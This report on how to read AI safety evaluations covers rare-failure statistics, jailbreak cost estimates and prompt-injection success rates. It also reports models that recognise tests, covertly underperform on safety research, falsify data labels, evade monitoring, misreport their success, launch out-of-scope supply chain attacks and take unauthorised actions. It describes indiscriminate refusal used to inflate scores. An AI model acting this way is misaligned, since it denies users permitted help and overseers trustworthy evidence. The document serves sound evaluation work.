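Panels and checklists can only use existing evidence, and the most serious failures may be too rare to have produced any. Suppose an assistant makes a small mistake in 1% of uses and causes a disaster in one use in a million, and that a disaster does as much harm as ten million small mistakes. Disasters then account for 99.9% of the expected harm. But a tester who runs 1,000 trials has only a 0.1% chance of seeing one, so the measured failure rate will almost certainly reflect only small mistakes.

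Rare severe failures barely affect an average, even when testing finds them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. It flagged severe misbehaviour, which includes deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If Astra had received ten times as many severe flags, its overall rate of minor and severe misbehaviour would have risen only from 13.7% to 14.2%, still far below Sol's 19.6%.

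### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million similar uses |
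|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, failure rates above 0.3% are hard to believe, but the true rate could be anywhere below that bound, including zero. An old method estimates the rate at about 0.1% by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the results. That estimate comes mostly from the method's starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely.

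Even the bound depends on assumptions that safety tests often break. The trials must be independent, but 1,000 trials made by running ten prompts 100 times each are not, because a model that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. The grader must catch every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The trials must also resemble later use, and the developer must not have changed the model since the test.

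An upper bound on a failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for the rate with that explanation, less than a tenth of the rate measured without it.

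Nobody can run billions of trials before a release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating the pattern among the riskiest queries to a much larger number of uses. This gets more information from each query than a pass or fail result. It still needs test queries that represent later use, which the paper suggests taking from past usage or a small beta test. Evaluators can also search for inputs that make the model fail. This may find failures that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

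### Many attempts at the same thing

If each attempt to make a model fail succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore need only an afternoon to defeat a model reported as "99% resistant".

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success would be only 1% if all 100 attempts succeeded or failed together, and 100% if each attempt covered a different weakness so that exactly one always worked. The figure also assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, but an attacker may learn from failures, and a developer may block the account.

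Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection give a real case. Its estimate of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over its scenarios, was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two very different patterns could produce Astra's 8.5%:

| Pattern | Success per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario is equally vulnerable | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
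| 8.5% of scenarios always succeed, the rest never | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Under the first pattern, Astra's developers would need to limit the number of attempts. Under the second, limits would hardly help, and the developers would need to fix particular weaknesses. Publishing the results for each scenario would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, uses a different kind of headline, the estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four models as they stood in the week of 13 July 2026. The fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus cyberattacks. Every model faced the same 1,500 attacks. A program combined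 1,000 of them at random from known components, and experts assembled the other 500.

| Model | Reliable jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The spread is more than a hundredfold, but it compares measured costs with a lower bound. An attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. More testing without a success would raise the bound even if the models stayed the same. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the random attacks could still work reliably on either model. The toolkit can generate more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean 300,000 working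 attacks, many of them near-duplicates.

The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak is often more informative than an average success rate when an attacker can choose and reuse an attack. Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed 5% of the time on average. On the first model, every attack works on 5% of requests. On the second, 5% of the attacks work on every request and the rest never work. The second model is much more dangerous, because an attacker who finds one of those attacks can use it as often as they like. The average success rate doesn't distinguish the two models, but the cost does, because only the second has a reliable jailbreak.

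The dollar figures are for an unskilled search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were reliable, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably spend far less than $58. Random search did find the right weak points, as its success rates and those of expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model. Cheap testing can therefore show a developer where to look first, even if it understates how bad the weakness is.

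FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. This is a large gap, because UK AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The price also doesn't reflect that once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

The launch announcement draws a broader claim from a single price than the technical report supports. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every field tested. But in the technical report, an attack counts towards that figure if it is reliable in at least one field, and none of the expert attacks was reliable against Grok 4.5 in biology.

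Evaluators can also measure how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards. In December 2025, the UK government reported that AISI's testers took minutes to find a reliable jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Expert time reflects skill and adaptation better than a fixed set of attacks does, but it depends on who the experts are, so outsiders would find the result harder to reproduce.

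Which model's figure matters depends on the decision. A company considering a chatbot needs the figure for that chatbot. A government that wants to stop people from getting help with weapons from AI models needs the figure for whichever model is easiest to break among those capable enough to help, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

### Results for a tested configuration

A safety result applies to a *configuration*, meaning the model and the instructions, tools, safeguards and surroundings it had during the test. In September 2026, UK AISI published results from simulated hacking exercises with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. It watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Such attacks were outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks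 despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

For its September test, AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. This let AISI see what Astra would try without them. OpenAI says AISI had also disabled the classifiers in a July test, to measure the model's underlying capability.

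The 29.2% rate is therefore evidence about how Astra tends to behave under pressure, but like the Zero Energy result, it does not describe the released product. If the classifiers stopped 90% of such attacks, the rate in the same exercises would fall to about 3%, and if they stopped 99%, it would fall to about 0.3%. AISI's test didn't measure what share of attacks the classifiers would stop.

The exercises also differed from ordinary use. AISI gave the models very difficult tasks, told them that earlier attempts had failed, and made internet access look as if someone had left it on by accident. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. A person might have refused, but Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and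 nobody yet knows how much this affected its actions.

Still, the result is a reasonable cause for concern about the product. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Models have already acted without authorisation on real systems, including in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI test in July.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In the results AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. Help Net Security's title, "despite being told not to", fits those two runs best. Someone who combined the title with the 29.2% figure would wrongly conclude that Astra ignores a clear ban in nearly a third of cases.

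Another test, designed by OpenAI, ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted weaknesses in the surrounding systems, which a well-behaved model should leave alone.

| Test of staying within scope | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the planted weaknesses | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a supply chain attack, September results | 6.3% | 29.2% |
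| AISI: instructions silent on internet access | – | 12.0% |
| AISI: instructions ruled internet access out | – | 0.4% |

OpenAI and AISI both ran these tests without the usual cyber safeguards, to see whether a blocked model would go outside its task. Averaging the results would make no sense, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to do so. Most of the tests in OpenAI's card support its headline that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, but AISI's result is a clear exception. OpenAI cautions that a zero on its own test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

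Even a standing instruction can change how two models compare. In simulated office work without a policy telling them when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra did so in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The rates without the policy are more relevant to a buyer who plans to replace the default instructions.

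A test's configuration can also raise a capability result in some ways and lower it in others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the Zero Energy network easier to defeat, including a Windows protection for stored credentials that AISI had turned off and software patches from before September. But AISI also thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. The score is therefore neither the most the models could achieve nor a fair guide to how they would perform on a typical company network.

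### Recording what nobody has tested

If nobody has tested a condition, the average leaves out any failures that would occur under it. The untested condition may be a language, a tool, a task that runs for days, or a level of access such as permission to make payments.

The next table describes a hypothetical office assistant.

| Condition | Share of expected use | Trials | Failures | Failure rate |
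|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in English | 60% | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Office tools, tasks under an hour | 25% | 1,000 | 0 | Below 0.3% |
| Chat in Swahili | 10% | 0 | – | Unknown |
| Office tools, tasks over a day | 5% | 0 | – | Unknown |

The assistant failed in 30 of 4,000 trials, or 0.75%, but the trials did not cover 15% of expected use. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.6%, if it never fails in the untested conditions, to nearly 16%, if it always does. A summary that reported 0.75% as the assistant's failure rate would leave out this range.

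A range that wide is of little use by itself, but evaluators can narrow it by stating their assumptions. They might use results from similar languages to argue that the rate in Swahili is at most 5%, and the trend on shorter tasks to argue that the rate on long ones is at most 20%. Those limits would lower the top of the range to about 2.2%. Readers who doubt either figure can substitute their own, which they can't do if the summary shows only 0.75%.

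The record should distinguish between "not tested", "tested with no failures in 1,000 trials" and "tested with the safeguards off". All three can end up as a blank or a zero in a summary, although they support very different conclusions. Evaluators can't list every possible condition, but they can at least list the languages, tools and access levels that the developer offers or the buyer intends to use.

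In its card, OpenAI acknowledges a gap in its measurements of communication between agents. During internal testing, the company noticed its agents communicating with other agents working for the same user, but none of the measurements it reports captures this behaviour. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in that part of the card, and a reader who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that they omit a known behaviour.

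The 54,218 replayed coding tasks were also limited to those that came from OpenAI's staff, involved at least one use of a tool, and had a conversation and workspace the company could reconstruct. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about internal use, because outside customers use its models differently. A summary that reports only the fall in severe flags omits this limit.

### Where an average works well

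Many harms are small and common, such as a wrong date in a summary or an unnecessary refusal, and their total matters more than the worst case. If an assistant makes an error that wastes five minutes in 2% of 100 million uses, its users lose about 167,000 hours. Cutting the rate to 1% would halve that loss. A minimum or worst-case rule would be useless here, because every assistant eventually makes such an error.

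Evaluators can also measure common failures more precisely than rare ones. If the true failure rate is 2%, 10,000 independent trials will usually give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%. In the replayed coding tasks, minor flags fell 30% from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the rarer severe flags fell 53%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval is about 28% to 32% for minor flags but about 30% to 69% for severe ones, even after more than 54,000 tasks.

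An average rate can predict total harm only if the test cases resemble ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its safety benchmarks from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent typical traffic. Those benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but multiplying their error rates by the number of users would greatly overstate the harm.

Small harms can also fall disproportionately on a few people. An assistant with a 2% error rate overall could have a 20% rate for the 5% of users who write in a particular language, and about 1% for everyone else. That 5% would then experience half of all errors. Publishing the rate for each language alongside the average would show this.

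## When models recognise tests or developers optimise for them

A model's failure rate in tests predicts its behaviour in use only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. Developers can also raise a score without making the model safer. In either case, the headline judgement can improve while the risk stays the same, even if every calculation is correct.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

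*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI discussed the problem on 3 December in *How we measure alignment* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company wrote that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last. The models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. OpenAI warned that this could make it overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

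The simplest measure is how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and it depends on the model's phrasing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports about 30% more such remarks from Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

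Anthropic's later cards also use evidence from the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results for four models.

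| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher | Largest understatement of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 1.8 times |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from Anthropic. Let a be the share of sessions in which awareness affects a choice, and m the measured rate of misbehaviour. If the model never misbehaves in those sessions, and behaves in real use as it does in the other sessions, the true rate is m/(1 − a). A measured rate of 2% for Mythos 5.2 would then mean a true rate of about 3.5%.

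That is a modest correction, but it relies on the measure catching nearly every case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If awareness actually shaped choices in 90% of sessions, the true rate could be ten times the measured one.

The table also doesn't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, and finds even the 43% hard to interpret because the wording is confusing and the results are incomplete.

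### Suppressing the signs in Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness by weakening a model's internal signs of it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. It recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI talking with a user. The difference between the two recordings gave a pattern associated with tests, which Anthropic then weakened during the behavioural audit.

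Interfering with a model's internal activity might change its behaviour regardless of what the pattern represents, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with patterns from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Reducing the pattern that distinguishes testing from conversation led to fewer remarks about being in a test and a moderate rise in misbehaviour. The irrelevant patterns and the other three patterns related to awareness had much smaller effects. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions rose most, while power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less. Anthropic found limited effects on its other evaluations.

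With the pattern reduced, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in an ordinary audit, though less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't establish that Opus 4.5 behaves better in use, because the comparison removed some test awareness only from Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the rise. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than the audit suggests. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, including real ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it justifies more caution about the audit score but doesn't provide a corrected one.

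### Awareness can make a model look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. Six models at OpenAI behaved worse in the test than in real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

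All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. They voiced suspicion of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so models also mistake real work for a test fairly often.

Success seemed to depend more on what a model thought the test was for than on whether it noticed the test. When models correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought the aim was to resist planted instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warning as the planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised success rates and naming the wrong one substantially lowered them.

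The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result shows that evaluators can't assume true behaviour is worse than measured behaviour.

A single correction for each model may not work either, because the effect of being watched may depend on what is being tested. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by researchers in India on ten mostly older models. The models chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy, sometimes with a hint that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the hint changed how often they followed the rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in these changes was specific to the combination of model and value, although the researchers couldn't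 fully separate the effect of the value from that of the rule's wording.

### Why agreement between indicators can mislead

If a model recognises one test in a suite, it may well recognise the others. This can bias an audit, a refusal benchmark and an outside evaluator's exercise at once. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on capability tests. The results of such tests may agree because they share a flaw.

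Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, that each test has a 50% chance of exposing it, and that a safe model always passes. The table gives the probability that a model that passes every test is dangerous. The last column assumes that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the whole suite and behaving well throughout.

| Tests passed | Independent tests | Possible recognition of the whole suite |
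|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

Five more clean results make it about 30 times less likely that the model is dangerous if the tests are independent. If recognition is shared across the tests, the extra results make almost no difference, and no number of them can bring the probability below about 2.2%.

A different kind of evidence would help more than another similar test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings, according to Help Net Security. Records of real work are less likely to look artificial, but they aren't completely independent. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks models may also understand its monitoring better than researchers think.

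### Finding answers that don't fit

The pattern of a model's answers can show a change in behaviour that its total score doesn't show. Under item response theory, a model that refuses the harmful requests that most models answer should also refuse the ones that nearly every model refuses. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable a model's answers are, given its estimated level.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models on 196 items from HarmBench, with a standing instruction that told the models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They call this "sandbagging", although here the instruction made the models look safer rather than less able. Depending on the version of the test, the models followed the instruction on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

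Person-fit flagged 80–100% of the runs in which the model was selectively cautious, depending on the wording of the instruction. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was uniformly cautious, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model.

To detect uniform caution, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's level from 40 items and flagged any large shift from its earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised the level by a median of 1.69 units, enough to increase the chance of refusal on an item of average discrimination (a = 1) from 50% to 84%. Using both checks, they detected 94–97% of runs, whether the caution was selective or uniform.

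These rates come from models following an instruction. The experiment didn't include a model that had learned in training to behave differently in tests, and such a model might vary its answers less noticeably. Person-fit also flags 10% of genuine models by design. If 5 models in 100 were selectively cautious and person-fit caught 90% of them, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

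A new model has no past results to compare with. For a model that has them, a real improvement in safety also shifts the estimate, and the baseline is wrong if the model recognised the earlier test too.

Anthropic ran a related check on Opus 4.6, looking for dangerous-capability tasks on which an early version from training clearly outperformed a later one. It found eight among about 200. Six had explanations, such as the later version refusing the task, or the task being nearly saturated and open to reward hacking. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the other two, though it suspected harmless variation. It accepts that the check could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentions.

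Matched tasks can reveal underperformance even when evaluators have no earlier results to compare. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities research. The gap shows that models underperforming without being told to is a practical problem for evaluators, though it doesn't establish a motive.

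### Goodhart's law and indiscriminate refusal

Developers can also raise a score without reducing risk, even if the model never recognises a test. *Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Even if the measure tracked the goal well before, people who have a reason to raise it find ways to do so that don't serve the goal.

The developer of a hypothetical model, Hazel, wants to raise its average safety score before release. The quickest way is to train Hazel to refuse any request that mentions a weapon, a drug or a password.

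| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests, test 1 | 80 | 98 |
| Refuses harmful requests, test 2 | 78 | 97 |
| Refuses harmful requests, test 3 | 82 | 99 |
| Answers harmless requests | 85 | 45 |
| Average | 81.25 | 84.75 |

Hazel's average rises by 3.5 points even though it now refuses more than half of the harmless requests in the test, perhaps including a nurse's question about an overdose. The new refusals may also do little to reduce serious harm, because many could be of crude requests whose answers would not have helped a capable attacker.

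Real suites can contain the same incentive. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, five test refusals of harmful requests and only one directly tests unnecessary refusals. In a plain average, gaining one point on each of those five offsets losing five points on the unnecessary-refusal test. They warn that a model can raise its aggregate score this way while becoming less useful.

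Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately shows when a model refuses more harmful requests simply by refusing more requests overall. Developers still have an incentive to game the results, because they can optimise for each published number.

### Training on test-like material

A model's training data may include the test questions or material that closely resembles them. Leaked answers make a score nearly meaningless. OpenAI had this concern about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

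Training on material similar to a test is harder to judge. A model trained on thousands of invented dilemmas may learn to behave well, or to recognise invented dilemmas. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses evidence of the second possibility from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the internal features that became much more prominent during alignment training related to fake, suspicious or fictional content. When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more.

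Part of the improvement from that training may therefore have depended on the model recognising artificial situations. But a model that learns to be suspicious of odd requests may also be safer in real use.

Optimising for a test can also work as intended. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests built from real failures resemble real use, so learning the quirks of the test does less to raise a model's score. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it is good evidence that a test can stay useful after a developer trains towards it.

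### Selective reporting

A developer with many results can improve its headline by choosing which ones to report. If two equally safe models take 17 independent tests, and each test has a 5% chance of making the newer model look significantly better, there is a 58% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁷) that at least one test will do so. The developer could report only that result, accurately, and mislead readers into thinking the newer model is safer.

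Real indicators differ enough that a summary's verdict can depend on which ones it includes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, with a 2.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. On the same tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking. A reader who saw only one of these results would get a misleading impression of Google's models.

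Choosing a version of the model has a similar effect. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and found that some were stronger in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. It used the scores from all of them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, so that a weak result from one version couldn't hide a strong result from another. This is the cautious choice, because an assessment based only on the weakest version would understate what the model can do, even if every score were accurate.

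What a developer leaves out can matter as much as what it chooses to include. For example, cheema criticised the Mythos 5.2 card because Anthropic reported how often awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices, but didn't estimate how that awareness affected the alignment results. The criticism doesn't suggest that Anthropic left this out to look better, but whatever the reason, readers trying to interpret the verdict still lack the estimate.

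### Tests that wear out

Even an honest developer's tests lose value as models improve. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced several tests of safeguards with harder ones because models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones. Most of the automated tests of AI research had also become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion.

A model may score near the ceiling because it has become safer or more capable, because it was trained on similar questions, or because it recognised the test. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

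Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Repeating last year's test exactly is usually good scientific practice, but here it can introduce a new bias. If a new model scores better, some of the gain may come from being better at recognising the test.

### Remedies and what they cost

A *held-out test* uses questions that developers can't see or train on. It works best alongside a public test of the same difficulty. If a model scores 95% on 400 public questions and 82% on 400 private ones, the 13-point gap is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The private questions might be harder, which the evaluator can check by seeing whether models released before the public test show the same gap.

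Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. The questions also become less private with use. A developer that runs its own model on them sees them, and repeated scores help it learn what scores well.

*Rotated tests* replace some or all of the questions at regular intervals. Writing new questions takes money and expert time, especially in fields such as biology where few people can write them. Rotation also makes it harder to compare results over time. Keeping some old questions in each edition helps because item response theory can then put models that answered different questions on a common scale, but the old questions are the most likely to leak. Neither secrecy nor rotation stops a model from recognising that it is being tested.

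Evaluators need tests that more closely resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one approach from OpenAI, which takes recent conversations with identifying details removed and simulates how a candidate model would behave in them. Models can still recognise the test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence because real conversations are private. This leaves some of the most informative data with the companies that have the most to gain from a good result.

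Outsiders can measure real use on a smaller scale. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. The sessions were not artificial tests, but they may not represent other users, and such evidence exists only once people are using a model.

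*Outside evaluators* reduce a developer's control over which tests it runs and which results it publishes. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. This stops a company from tuning a model only to its own tests, although each company was evaluating a competitor. Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, but it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

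Giving outside evaluators access makes their work more informative but also more dependent on the developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

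Apollo is assigning six people for four months, or two person-years, to examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. Developers that release a new model every few weeks can't review each one that thoroughly before launch. They would have to rely on the review of an earlier model, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

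## Testing a headline and reporting it

Few people who rely on a headline can rerun the tests behind it. They can often check the headline itself, though, because developers and index-makers publish many of the figures that went into it. A thorough check has six steps:

1. Restate the claim in full, including the model, its configuration, the comparison and the intended use.
2. Recompute the result under other choices that a reasonable evaluator might have made.
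3. Leave out each indicator in turn.
4. Work out how far measurement error could move the result.
5. Compare the headline with something outside the tests, such as incidents in real use.
6. Set a date or an event after which to check again.

Restating the claim precisely often narrows it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The figure is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of MATH, as Artificial Analysis presents it. Similarly, Anthropic's "very low risk" becomes "very low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in the developer's own judgement".

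A reader can test a verdict reached by judgement even though there is no formula to recompute. They can set aside each piece of evidence in turn and ask whether the rest still supports the conclusion.

### Changing the weights and dropping indicators

*Sensitivity analysis* means recomputing a result under other defensible choices to see whether it changes. The OECD manual lists seven things to vary, including the treatment of missing data, the common scale, the weights and the aggregation formula.

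The invented models A, B and C have plain averages of 76.25, 75 and 75.75. Suppose that safeguard strength has weight w and the other three indicators share the rest equally. The composites are then:

- A: 91.7 − 61.7w
- B: 75
- C: 77.7 − 7.7w

| Weight on safeguard strength | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal weights) | 76.25 | 75 | 75.75 | A |
| 0.30 | 73.2 | 75 | 75.4 | C |
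| 0.40 | 67.0 | 75 | 74.6 | B |

A leads when w is below 0.26, C leads from 0.26 to 0.35, and B leads above 0.35. Equal weighting sets w at 0.25, so A loses its lead if w rises by one percentage point, and it is last at 0.28. No evaluator could justify a weight that precisely, so the headline "A is the safest of the three" mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of weights.

A broader test varies all four weights. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A beats B in 61% of them and beats C in 54%.

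Dropping one indicator at a time, with equal weights on the remaining three, is just as damaging to A.

| Indicator left out | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 70.0 | 75 | 68.3 | B |
| Answers harmless requests | 71.7 | 75 | 82.7 | C |
| Resists prompt injection | 71.7 | 75 | 74.3 | B |
| Safeguard strength | 91.7 | 75 | 77.7 | A |

A ranks first only when the evaluator leaves out A's one bad result. When a single indicator decides the winner, the reader should check that indicator before anything else. On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, for example, one benchmark about viruses accounted for nearly all of Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5.

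Some findings hold in every version of the test. Model D, which scored 20, 95, 20 and 20, comes last at every value of w and whichever indicator the evaluator drops, so a buyer can rule it out without deciding how to weight the indicators.

### Carrying measurement error through

Suppose each score in the example has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent. Each model's average of four scores then has a standard error of 2/√4, or 1 point, and the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.4 points. A leads C by only 0.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the models, the chance that A's true average is the highest is about 57%.

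However, errors in different metrics are often not independent. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies composites whose metrics all come from the same test cases. An unusually easy batch of cases can raise several metrics at once, so averaging them cancels less of the error.

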